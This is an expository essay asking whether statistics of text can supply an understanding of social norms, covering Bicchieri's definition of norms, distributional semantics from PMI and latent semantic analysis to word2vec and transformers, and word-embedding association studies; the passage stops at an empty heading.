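# Can the statistics of text supply an understanding of social norms?

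## The question and what a social norm is

People constantly judge whether behaviour suits the place where it happens. The informal rules they use are called social norms, and hardly anyone learns them from a rulebook. Laughing is fine at a party and inappropriate at a funeral, but laughing at a job interview or reading in church is harder to judge. When researchers asked American survey participants to rate reading in church from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), the average answer was about 6.5.

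Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions of this kind too. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings of 555 everyday scenes than any of the 555 participants did, although its rating for reading in church, 2.73, was badly wrong. The model had no direct experience of churches or interviews, and any information it had about them came mostly from text. Could such a system understand the rule, or can it only reproduce what people tend to write? The question matters in practice because AI assistants and social robots have to anticipate how people will judge behaviour, as Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) point out in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in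 everyday norms*. It is also a question about meaning and minds, and making progress on it requires first saying what a norm is.

### What makes a rule a social norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. That will do for ordinary talk, but a criminal statute fits the description as well as a rule against staring at strangers does. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), set out something stricter, and the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives the definition in full. Take a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

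- They know that R exists and that it applies in situations of type S.
- They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided they believe that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect them to follow it.

Bicchieri calls a belief about what others do an empirical expectation, and a belief about what others think one should do a normative expectation. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes a normative expectation as a second-order belief, meaning a belief about other people's beliefs. For some people, that belief is enough reason to conform. Others conform only if they also think that someone may punish or reward them.

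Tipping shows how the parts fit together. A driver tips at a roadside diner she will never visit again, though the waiter can't punish her if she doesn't. She believes that customers tip and that people think customers should. She may leave nothing in a foreign country, where she is unsure which rule applies.

Bicchieri restricts social norms to situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could still gain from cooperation. Game theorists call these mixed-motive games, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who cares only about her own payoff defects, because she gets 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.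 If a norm of cooperation exists and she has the expectations that support it, she likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then exploiting a cooperator, and being exploited least. She now wants to match the other player's choice. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem, for as long as she believes that the other player follows it too. This is consistent with repeated laboratory games of this type, in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect.

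Shouting on a bus resembles the prisoner's dilemma in that the shouter gets any satisfaction from it while the other passengers have to put up with the noise. The survey that produced the American ratings, *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023), found that the behaviours people consider least appropriate tend to be those that can bother bystanders and give little pleasure to the person doing them. The pattern has exceptions, and the study acknowledges that norms against sex in public must depend on something else.

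Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even if hardly anyone acts on it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and acquire a claim to a favour. They were avoiding situations where the norm of reciprocity would apply, which makes sense only if the norm existed. A norm can also persist without people's approval, if each person privately dislikes the rule but assumes that everyone else obeys it out of conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Because the definition ties a norm to a particular population, the same rule may be a norm in one place and not in another. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, found such differences for behaviours as ordinary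 as eating, singing and using a phone. Asking whether a model knows the norm for reading in church therefore requires specifying the population.

Bicchieri offers the definition as a reconstruction and stresses that most compliance is automatic, so people need not reason their way to a tip. The beliefs behind compliance are dispositions, which people often notice only when someone acts against what they expect. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless objects to her starting point because it builds norms out of individuals' attitudes. He thinks this gives the attitudes an indefensible priority over norms.

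### Habits, conventions, laws and moral rules

A useful test of whether a practice is a social norm is to ask whether people would keep doing it if everyone else stopped. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but they would wear them whatever others did, because it is cold. Wearing a coat is therefore a shared habit rather than a social norm.

A convention depends on what others do, but following it serves each person's own interest. A trader on a stock exchange floor signals with her fingers how many shares she wants. If she makes up her own signals, she loses the trade, but nobody blames her.

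Unlike social norms, laws are codified and carry formal penalties. If a country has a statute against bribing officials but bribery is widespread and tolerated, it probably has no social norm against bribery.

For Bicchieri, moral rules require a commitment that doesn't depend on what other people do. She would recoil from killing someone even in a world without rules or rights. In a footnote she allows that such commitments can collapse where murder is a daily and accepted event, citing the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers. Her claim is about people's ordinary reasons for obeying a moral rule, which do not include the fact that others obey it.

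These categories overlap. Informal dress on a Friday is a fashion among office workers, but a teenage gang in Los Angeles may treat its dress code as proof of loyalty and punish anyone who departs from it. Driving on the right began as a pure convention, yet people blame a driver who ignores it because he endangers others. Manners are hard to classify. Bicchieri lists etiquette among the conventions early in her chapter, but later argues that many such rules have become social norms, since people feel entitled to a greeting and resent a stranger who stands too close. Much of the behaviour that researchers have asked language models about, such as belching in a lift or talking on the phone at a family dinner, involves manners.

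### What people do and what people approve of

The word "norm" is also ambiguous. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated descriptive norms, or what most people do, from injunctive norms, or what most people approve or disapprove of. They argued that descriptive norms influence people by providing evidence about what is sensible, while injunctive norms do so through the prospect of praise or blame.

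In one of their experiments, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the garage or strewn it with rubbish. In the dirty garage, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. Americans disapproved of littering in both cases, but the evidence of how others had behaved differed. Some visitors had just watched someone drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the state of the floor. Among them, the gap grew to 54% against 6%.

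What people approve of can also conflict with what they do. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) laid marked pieces of wood along the paths of Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where theft by visitors had become a serious problem. When a sign reported that many past visitors had removed wood, visitors took 7.92% of the pieces (19 of 240). When a sign asked people not to remove wood, they took 1.67% (5 of 300). These counts are small enough that a few visitors could have changed the result considerably. Still, a warning that "everyone does this" might encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

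A social norm in Bicchieri's sense needs both elements, because people must expect others to follow the rule and to think that one should. (She uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than Cialdini does, for fashions and similar patterns that people follow because others do.) Appropriateness ratings capture the injunctive element. The norm consensus, which is the average rating that a sample of people gives to a behaviour in a situation, measures approval. It does not directly show how often people read in church, or whether those who do would stop if they thought that others minded.

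### How a language model learns

A corpus is a body of text. The corpus used to train a present-day language model includes a large share of the public web, along with books, articles and computer code. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before. After the words "At the funeral she tried not to", for example, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including "cry" and "laugh". The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After trillions of such steps, the predictions reflect spelling, grammar, many facts, and how people in stories react when somebody laughs at a funeral.

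Before post-training, the model can learn what is appropriate only from its corpus. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers, and on ratings, by people or by other models, of which answers are better. This makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People who rate answers draw on their own sense of tact and decency, so post-training can pass on judgements of appropriateness more directly than text prediction does.

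Strimling and colleagues credit their result to "statistical learning over linguistic data alone", but they tested finished commercial products, and such a test cannot separate what the models learned from the corpus from what they learned from raters during post-training. Some of the products had learned from images as well. Post-training also complicates Bicchieri's 2006 claim that people can learn uncodified prohibitions, such as the one against staring at someone you pass, only by trial and error. A model gets no such trials from predicting text but gets something a little like them in post-training, although its errors there are bad answers and it never faces a stranger's reaction.

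### Four questions and two answers

The question of whether the statistics of text can supply an understanding of social norms combines four questions, and people who argue about it often answer different ones.

1. Is the information in the text at all? Writers may not bother to record what every reader already takes for granted, for instance that churchgoers read from hymn books.
2. If the information is there, can a learner that works only from patterns among words extract it?
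3. Does what the learner extracts have meaning? Its word "church" might be about churches, or it might only stand in relations to other words.
4. Does having all this amount to understanding the norm, including the "should" in it, or only to predicting what people will say about it?

Finding information in text does not show that anything understands it. An encyclopedia, for example, contains information about funerals but does not understand them. Someone could likewise accept that a model reproduces human ratings to the second decimal place and still deny that its words refer to anything.

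Some people answer yes, starting from the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. They hold that cultural knowledge can likewise emerge from which words occur together, and they take the models' accuracy as evidence that one can know how to behave in a church without having been in one. Others answer that predicting a rating is different from understanding a norm. They hold that words need grounding, a connection to the world through perception or action and not only through other words, or that understanding a norm requires living under it, feeling its force, or caring about it. Strimling and colleagues regard their results as a challenge to strong claims that social knowledge requires bodily experience, but they also suggest that complete social understanding may require it.

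## How word counts become meanings

The distributional hypothesis is several decades older than language models. It grew out of the American linguist Zellig Harris's attempt to describe a language without relying on anyone's sense of what its words mean. He recorded the surroundings in which each element occurs, first for speech sounds and later for larger units, and grouped elements that occur in similar surroundings. Lenci (2008) recounts in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* that Harris then applied the method to meaning. In his view, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are near-synonyms because speakers can swap them in most sentences. In 1954 he stated the general principle that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their distributions (the contexts in which they occur) tend to differ.

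The British linguist J. R. Firth summarized the idea in 1957, writing, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." A few neighboring words are often enough. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) describes a 1955 experiment in which Abraham Kaplan showed people an ambiguous word with only two words on either side. They could almost always tell which sense the writer meant.

Over the following decades, linguists mostly lost interest. The generative school looked for principles in the speaker's mind and dismissed statistics from collections of text. Dictionary makers and corpus linguists kept studying words through their contexts, and statistical methods returned to computational linguistics from the late 1980s.

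### Counting whispers in church

Suppose someone divides a corpus into 1,000,000 windows, each a short stretch of text. "Whisper" occurs in 1,000 windows, "church" in 2,000, and both together in 40. Is 40 a lot? "Church" occurs in 0.2% of all windows, so if the two words had nothing to do with each other, it should turn up in about 2 of the 1,000 windows that contain "whisper". The actual count is 20 times higher. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

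PMI(whisper, church) = log₂(40 / 2) = log₂(20) ≈ 4.3

With logarithms to base 2, each additional point means that the words occur together twice as often relative to chance. A value of 0 means that they occur together exactly as often as expected by chance. Now suppose that "shout" also occurs in 1,000 windows but shares only 1 with "church". The number expected by chance is again 2, so the PMI is log₂(1/2) = −1.

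The counts seem to reflect a rule of behaviour, but the two values are not equally reliable. Forty shared windows are too many to be an accident when chance predicts 2. One shared window could easily be an accident, because unrelated words with these frequencies would share one window or none about 40% of the time. Showing that two words appear together less often than chance predicts takes far more text than showing that they appear together more often. This makes norms harder to study, since many of them are prohibitions. The count for "shout" and "church" also rises when a parent in a novel tells a child never to shout in church, just as it would if a character shouted there.

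To cover a whole vocabulary, researchers put the values in a table, or matrix, with a row for each word and a column for each context word. A word's row is a list of numbers, called a vector, that summarises which words it tends to occur with. With 50,000 words, the table has 2.5 billion cells. Most pairs never occur together, and for them the formula takes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

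The usual remedy is to replace every negative value with 0. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg support this with the intuition that people easily think of things that go with Canada, such as snow, but struggle to name things that don't, such as deserts. The remedy works well in tests of word similarity, but according to *Why So Down?* (2019), it is unclear what the discarded values contained. In the example, the −1 for "shout" and "church" becomes 0, the same value as for two unrelated words, so a behaviour that people avoid in church would look the same as one that has nothing to do with churches.

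### Why opposites land close together

Two words have similar distributions if their rows are similar. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the rows, treated as vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the table has no negative values, the cosine runs from 0, for words with no contexts in common, to 1, for words whose rows have the same proportions.

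The small table below uses invented values, apart from the two worked out above, with the −1 set to 0.

| | church | crowd | voice | heard | name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 4.3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| shout | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| candle | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "whisper" and "shout", the products add up to 34, the lengths are about 7.2 and 6.6, and the cosine is 0.72. The cosine for "whisper" and "candle" is only 0.59, although both words are strongly associated with churches. People whisper and shout with their voices, hear others do both, and whisper or shout names. These shared contexts outweigh the difference over "church". Keeping the −1 would lower the cosine for "whisper" and "shout" to 0.62, still closer than "whisper" and "candle".

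Opposites are often close for this reason. News can be good or bad, so "good" and "bad" occur in the same places in the same kinds of sentence. "Polite" and "rude" probably do too, since both describe how people behave towards one another. Closeness in such a table is therefore a poor measure of approval. Sahlgren accepts that simple distributional models cannot separate synonyms from opposites, but he doesn't think this makes similarity useless. When people are asked how similar two words are, they answer quickly, without wanting the term explained, and largely agree with one another.

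He also distinguishes two relations that are both often called similarity. Words that occur together, such as "whisper" and "church", have a syntagmatic relation, while words that can replace each other, such as "whisper" and "shout", have a paradigmatic one. To show the difference, he built two models from the same ten million words of school texts and looked up the neighbours of "knife" in each. The first model compared words by the passages of about 150 words in which they occurred, and the neighbours included "cut" and "blade", along with "Noni" and "Nimuk", a boy and his dog in a story about a knife. The second compared words by the two words on either side, and the neighbours included "hammer", "shovel", "pencil" and "hat".

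Whether a behaviour suits a place is closer to a syntagmatic question. It concerns how "shout" relates to "church", and depends little on how similar "shout" and "whisper" are in general. A model could represent the two verbs as similar overall and still record the relevant difference in the "church" column.

### How compression fills the gaps

A real table of word counts is mostly empty, and many of its gaps don't show that two words are unrelated. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, explain why related words may never appear together. A writer who has called someone "overweight" has no need to add "corpulent". "Gears" and "brakes" belong to different parts of a car, so a passage about one may not mention the other. But both occur with "cars", which links them indirectly, while "semantic" and "carburetor" have no such link. Their method, latent semantic analysis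 (LSA), uses these indirect links.

Landauer and Dumais took a sample, averaging about 150 words, from each of the 30,473 articles in an encyclopedia for young students. They counted how often each of 60,768 words occurred in each sample, ignoring word order. They then converted the counts to logarithms and gave less weight to words spread evenly over many articles, because such words reveal little about the topic. This weighting serves much the same purpose as PMI.

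Landauer and Dumais then compressed the table using singular value decomposition. This technique breaks the table into patterns in which certain words tend to occur in certain texts, and ranks the patterns by how much of the table they account for. Landauer and Dumais kept the top 300 or so, which gave each word a vector of about 300 numbers, one for its part in each pattern. Short vectors like these are now called word embeddings.

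Throwing information away can help by forcing the remaining estimates to agree with one another. Landauer and Dumais imagine Jack on a hill, describing three houses to Jill by telephone. He estimates that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. Jill can draw a triangle with those sides. Then Jack mentions that all three houses stand on one straight road. His estimates must contain errors, because the two short distances should add up to the long one, so Jill corrects them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Representing thousands of words in only 300 dimensions forces similar corrections, because every estimate has to fit with all the others. As a result, words that never appeared together can end up close together.

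LSA was tested on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, each asking which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word. It chose the word with the highest cosine and scored 64.4%, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. Its errors somewhat resembled theirs, with a correlation of 0.44 between the cosines of the wrong answers and how often students picked them. Most of LSA's success depended on compression. After a correction for guessing, the score was about 53% with 300 dimensions, 16% with the uncompressed table, and 13% with two or three dimensions.

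The "Plato's problem" of the title is that people seem to know more than their experience could have taught them. Vocabulary growth is a measurable example. An American child of about 12 learns 10 to 15 new words a day, less than one of them from direct teaching. Most must come from reading, since the majority of English words rarely occur in speech. Yet when researchers test children before and after they read a text, only about one word per 20 paragraphs goes from wrong to right, which amounts to 2.5 words a day for a child who reads 50 paragraphs daily.

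Landauer and Dumais proposed that the missing words are ones the child did not read that day. A paragraph about ships improves her grasp of "ship", but it also slightly adjusts the places of "harbour", "cargo" and thousands of other words. They estimated the size of this effect by replacing test words with nonsense words in varying numbers of texts, and by varying how many other texts LSA processed. Texts containing a test word helped, and so did texts without it. They fitted an equation to the results and applied it to the reading history of a typical schoolchild. Each paragraph added about 0.05 words to her vocabulary through the words it contained and 0.15 through all the others. At 50 paragraphs a day, this comes to 10 words a day, with three quarters of the gain coming indirectly.

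The arithmetic shows that such a mechanism could close the gap, but not that children use it. Extrapolating from an encyclopedia to a child's whole vocabulary depends heavily on the fitted equation, and "knowing" a word here means little more than recognising a synonym. Landauer and Dumais acknowledge that they left aside what words refer to and how people use them in practice.

Indirect learning matters for norms because nobody writes down every combination of behaviour and place. Text about burping, swearing, churches and temples could indicate whether belching is acceptable in a chapel, even if no author has mentioned the two together. Such an inference is reliable only if the similarities it draws on are relevant to the norm. Chapels and concert halls have a lot in common, including silence and rows of seats, but applause after a performance is expected only in the concert hall.

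### Predicting neighbours instead of counting them

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that learns word embeddings without building a table. It starts with two random vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. It then goes through the corpus one pair at a time. Given a real pair, such as "whisper" with "church" nearby, it adjusts the two vectors to increase their dot product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It also draws a few random neighbours for "whisper" as decoys and lowers the dot product for each. In effect, it learns to tell real pairs from decoys, estimating the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + e^(−dot product)).

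In 2014 Levy and Goldberg proved that the most common version of word2vec implicitly reconstructs a table of PMI values. Many researchers had thought its method was quite different from counting, because it looked different and worked so well. The earlier numbers show why word2vec recovers PMI, if we treat them as counts of neighbouring word pairs instead of windows. Suppose that word2vec draws 5 decoys for each real pair. "Whisper" occurs in 1,000 real pairs, so it gets 5,000 decoys. "Church" makes up 0.2% of all neighbours, so about 10 of those decoys will be "church". During training, "whisper" and "church" therefore appear together 40 times as a real pair and about 10 times as a decoy. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 40/50, or 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1.

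The formula for the probability makes the dot product equal to the natural logarithm of these odds, about 1.4. And the odds of 4 are just the ratio of 20 from the counting example divided by the 5 decoys. In general, where k is the number of decoys per real pair, training is heading for

dot product(word, neighbour) = PMI(word, neighbour) − log k

"Shout" and "church" have 1 real pair and about 10 decoys, so the odds are 1 to 10 and the dot product is −2.3. An unrelated pair would get −1.6. Word2vec can therefore record that two words appear together less often than chance predicts, which the table can't do because its negative values are set to 0.

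The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough to give every pair its own best value. Vectors of a few hundred numbers can only approximate those values, and word2vec approximates them most closely for the most frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg trained it on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and measured how far the result was from the best possible value of its training objective. With 5 decoys, the deviation was 39.3% for vectors of 100 numbers and 7.1% for vectors of 1,000. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) later derived the same table without Levy and Goldberg's assumptions.

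In practice, compressing a PMI table directly worked at least as well as word2vec for judging word similarity, but word2vec was better at analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". Even so, the proof means that a neural network that learns to predict neighbouring words draws on the same evidence as a tally of word pairs. Most users of word2vec keep only the word vectors and discard the neighbour vectors, although it takes one of each to recover how strongly "shout" goes with "church".

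### Weak and strong versions of the hypothesis

Landauer and Dumais's cautious interpretation of this kind of success was that patterns of usage contain much of the information needed to pass a vocabulary test. They also suggested, more radically, that people acquire their knowledge through something like LSA.

Lenci makes a more general distinction between weak and strong versions of the distributional hypothesis. Under the weak version, meaning influences how people use words, so a researcher can study usage to learn about meaning. This claims only a correlation and is compatible with nearly any theory of meaning, including the theory that a word means the thing it stands for. The strong version makes a causal claim, that repeated encounters with a word in context form a speaker's mental representation of it. Lenci attributes this view to the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles,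 who argued in 1991 that knowing a word is knowing how to use it, and that people learn this by observing how others use it.

One of Lenci's examples suggests how an evaluation could be learned from usage. The verb "cause" tends to occur with bad events, such as accidents or damage, although its definition doesn't require them to be bad. In experiments by Onnis and colleagues, such tendencies affected how people processed sentences. If usage can give "cause" a negative connotation, it could do the same for a word like "loitering".

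Some people make a still stronger claim, that a word's meaning consists in its usage. Usage could teach someone a meaning without this being true. A child might learn from stories what a church is, but "church" would still mean the building and not the stories. Sahlgren comes closest to the stronger claim. He says that distributional models capture "the meanings that are in the text", rather than those in people's heads or out in the world. He argues that the complaint that text alone cannot provide a full semantics is therefore irrelevant, because his approach recognises no meanings apart from relations between words. This answers the complaint only by narrowing what "meaning" covers. Someone who asks whether a model understands the word "church" is usually asking about one of the kinds of meaning that Sahlgren excludes.

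Lenci and Sahlgren, in *Distributional Semantics*, describe the field as a theory of meaning, a practical method, a computational framework and a cognitive hypothesis. This makes it easy to take success in one role as support for another. GPT-4.5's accuracy in predicting appropriateness ratings is good evidence that text, together with whatever post-training added, correlates with norms. It provides little evidence about how people learn norms, and no evidence about whether a norm consists in patterns of words.

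### The structuralist inheritance

Sahlgren traces the idea of meaning within the text to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* appeared in 1916. Saussure compared language to chess, where a piece is a bishop because of how its moves differ from those of the other pieces. French "mouton" and English "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat, so "sheep" has a narrower range of use in English than "mouton" has in French. Linguists call this approach structuralism.

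In *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, the sociologist Arseniev-Koehler (2021) identifies three structuralist premises that embeddings can carry: that meaning is relational, that it is coherent, and that it can be studied as a static system. Critics have attacked all three for decades, and she asks which of their objections apply to embeddings.

Embeddings are relational, which means that they define a word such as "church" only by its position among other words. The standard objection is that people also connect words to objects, sensations and events. They can recognise a recession in a chart of share prices as well as in a sentence. Arseniev-Koehler thinks this counts against the strong reading of the distributional hypothesis but not the weak one, which doesn't require relations between words to be the whole of meaning. She also thinks the objection is limited, because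 people use "royalty" and "subjective" without trouble, although most have never been royalty and there is nothing to point at for "subjective". She suggests a middle position, in which meaning correlates with usage and people learn it partly from usage. Many of the words in which people state norms, such as "rude" or "appropriate", seem to fit this well, since nobody can point at rudeness as they can at a dog. People do have some evidence of rudeness beyond words, though, because they see the faces of those who have been offended.

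Adding other kinds of data changes what a model learns. In word2vec, the nearest neighbours of "apple" are "apples", "pear", "fruit" and "berry". In a version also trained on sounds, they are "bite", "snack", "chips" and "chew".

Structuralists also tended to see meaning in terms of paired opposites, such as good and evil, and critics found this too crude. Arseniev-Koehler thinks the same criticism applies to much work with embeddings, including studies of stereotypes and morality. In this work, researchers draw a line between two opposed words and measure where other words fall along it. Such lines match human ratings well for gender and less well for race. Researchers who rate appropriateness from 0 to 9 likewise assume that a single line is enough to capture it.

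Static embeddings such as word2vec treat a word's meaning as coherent. Each word gets one vector, whatever its uses, so "depression" gets a blend of the illness and the economic slump. Arseniev-Koehler considers these embeddings fully open to the objection that real usage is less consistent. Newer contextualised embeddings compute a fresh vector each time a word occurs, based on the words around it. She cites a 2019 finding that a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextualised vectors. For many tasks, though, the newer embeddings did only slightly better than static ones.

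She notes that even contextualised embeddings take account of who is speaking, where, and why only as far as the text reveals it. This is a serious limitation for learning norms, which differ between populations. A corpus that mixes writers from Texas, Lagos and Seoul yields an average that may not match the norms of any of the three places.

Saussure's followers studied language as if it stood still and then struggled to explain how it changes. Arseniev-Koehler finds the same weakness in methods that compress a finished table of counts. Neural embeddings do better in principle, because every new piece of text adjusts the vectors and a researcher can save them at any point during training. In practice, tracking change remains difficult, because researchers usually train separate embeddings for each period, and each period needs a large corpus. Everyday norms have grown more permissive over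 time, so a model trained on a century of books may average together rules that never applied at the same time.

### Is a transformer still distributional?

The language models behind today's chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network that computes contextualised vectors on a very large scale. Each word or word fragment starts with a fixed vector, much like one from word2vec. Each layer of the network then updates this vector with information from earlier parts of the text, giving more weight to the parts that are relevant to that word or fragment. The network uses the final vectors to predict the next piece of text. The context can be many thousands of words long, and the order of those words affects the vectors.

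There is a good case that this is still distributional. When a model is trained on text alone, its only evidence is which pieces of language occur in which contexts. Harris worked with whole environments and never limited the idea to pair counts. *What Large Language Models Know*, from the University of Virginia School of Data Science, is critical of the idea but also places ChatGPT in this tradition. It says that an old dogma, that language is autonomous, has survived into the age of language models through the distributional hypothesis. Sequences unsurprisingly reveal more than pairs do. *Latent trees*, a post on the blog Language Log, points out that the grammatical structure of sentences is implicit in the statistics of word sequences, and that algorithms that exploit this have existed for some 70 years.

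The case for answering no begins with the fact that counting which words appear together ignores their order. "You may whisper in church but not shout" and "You may shout in church but not whisper" contain exactly the same words. A method that counts which words share a sentence, as LSA counts which words share a text, therefore extracts the same information from both, even though the second sentence reverses the actual norm. A transformer can tell them apart, because it can learn to make "shout" more likely than "whisper" after "You may whisper in church but not".

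Counting longer sequences would not close the gap. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table of pairs has 2.5 billion cells, but a table of ten-word sequences would have about 10⁴⁷, and almost every sequence a model is given is new. The model therefore has to generalise, and what it learns in order to do so may look nothing like a summary of counts. If "distributional" refers to methods that count co-occurrences, there is reason to say that transformers are not distributional. Post-training moves finished chatbots even further from such methods.

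The disagreement is partly about what "the statistics of text" means, and the definition changes what the evidence can show. Counts of word pairs can show that whispering and churches go together, but not reliably whether people allow whispering there, forbid it or merely talk about it. Sequence prediction can capture much more. For example, to predict the next word after "A man started shouting at the funeral, and the other mourners", a model has to make "stared" more likely than "cheered", which depends on how people react to a breach of the norm. Finding a social association in static embeddings therefore shows that even very crude statistics contain it, but failing to find one there is little evidence about transformers.

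The distinction makes no difference, however, to the objection that words need a connection to the world, because a longer context still gives a model only words, though more of them and in a more informative order.

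## Social associations found in word statistics

Static embeddings are a good test of how much social knowledge the simplest word statistics contain, because they are learned only from which words occur near each other. They get no post-training, so they aren't shaped by human raters' judgments of what is polite.

### An association test for words

Psychologists sometimes measure attitudes by how quickly people respond. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), participants sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairs are reversed. Psychologists use the difference in speed to measure which concepts people link.

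In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the response times with cosines between word vectors. They kept the word lists from the psychological studies and took their vectors from GloVe, a static embedding that compresses word-pair counts, in this case from 840 billion words of web text. Let A be a set of pleasant words, such as "caress" and "sunrise", and B a set of unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "vomit". The association score of a word w is

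s(w) = mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B

If X is a set of flowers and Y an equally large set of insects, the effect size is

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose "tulip" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones. Its score is the difference, 0.20. If every flower scored 0.20 and every insect −0.20, the means would differ by 0.40, the standard deviation would be 0.20, and d would be 2, its maximum. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the test splits the same words into two groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large.

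Caliskan and colleagues reproduced the human association in all eight IATs that they tried.

| Association | d, people | d, word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
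| Mathematics male, arts female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science male, arts female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns use different scales, since one comes from differences among people and the other from differences among words. A high d also means only that the two groups separate cleanly, even if the gap between them is small. Scores of 0.02 for every flower and −0.02 for every insect would also give a d of 2. And d doesn't show whether flowers are pleasant and insects neutral, or flowers neutral and insects unpleasant. This distinction matters a lot for norms, because whispering in church might be good or merely less bad than shouting.

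An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), compares the result to an average over everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to see how much the writers differ. A rule that everyone accepts and one that divides the population could look the same.

The associations also match behaviour. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with European American names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview. In GloVe, those names are closer to pleasant words than the African American names are. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that anyone explaining a prejudice should first check whether people could have absorbed it along with their language. Word vectors have already helped psychologists study other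 kinds of thinking and behaviour. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) go further and argue that because the vectors also reproduce human-like attitudes, the same mechanisms must produce people's implicit attitudes. But the resemblance alone can't establish where attitudes come from. Prejudiced people also write prejudiced text, so the correlation would exist even if nobody had ever picked up an attitude from reading.

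Like norms, these associations differ between populations. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the test to Wikipedia in 82 languages and to web text in 75, and found stronger gender stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries.

### Do the vectors follow facts or stereotypes?

Caliskan and colleagues also scored the names of 50 occupations by how much closer they were to female words than to male ones. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in each occupation. This might suggest that word counts record what people do, which would make them a source on descriptive norms.

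*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) provides data that can test this conclusion. Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of words for women and of words for men, and measured how much closer each occupation's word was to one average than to the other. In vectors trained on Google News, this gap accounted for 46% of the variation in women's share of an occupation (on a logarithmic scale). That is a weaker relationship than the correlation of 0.90 above, which corresponds to 81%. Occupations with about as many women as men showed almost no gap. The relationship was similar in vectors from each decade between 1910 and 1990, and the vectors shifted as women entered more occupations.

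Crowdworkers also rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Their ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 41% for the employment figures. When both were included in the same regression, only the stereotype ratings remained a significant predictor. The vectors seem to reflect what people think about jobs more closely than who does them.

This gives some hope of finding norms in text, because norms also depend on what people think. But a stereotype differs from a norm, since someone can expect a nurse to be a woman without disapproving of men who become nurses. The vector for "nurse" would look much the same whether or not people disapproved.

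### Drawing a line between opposites

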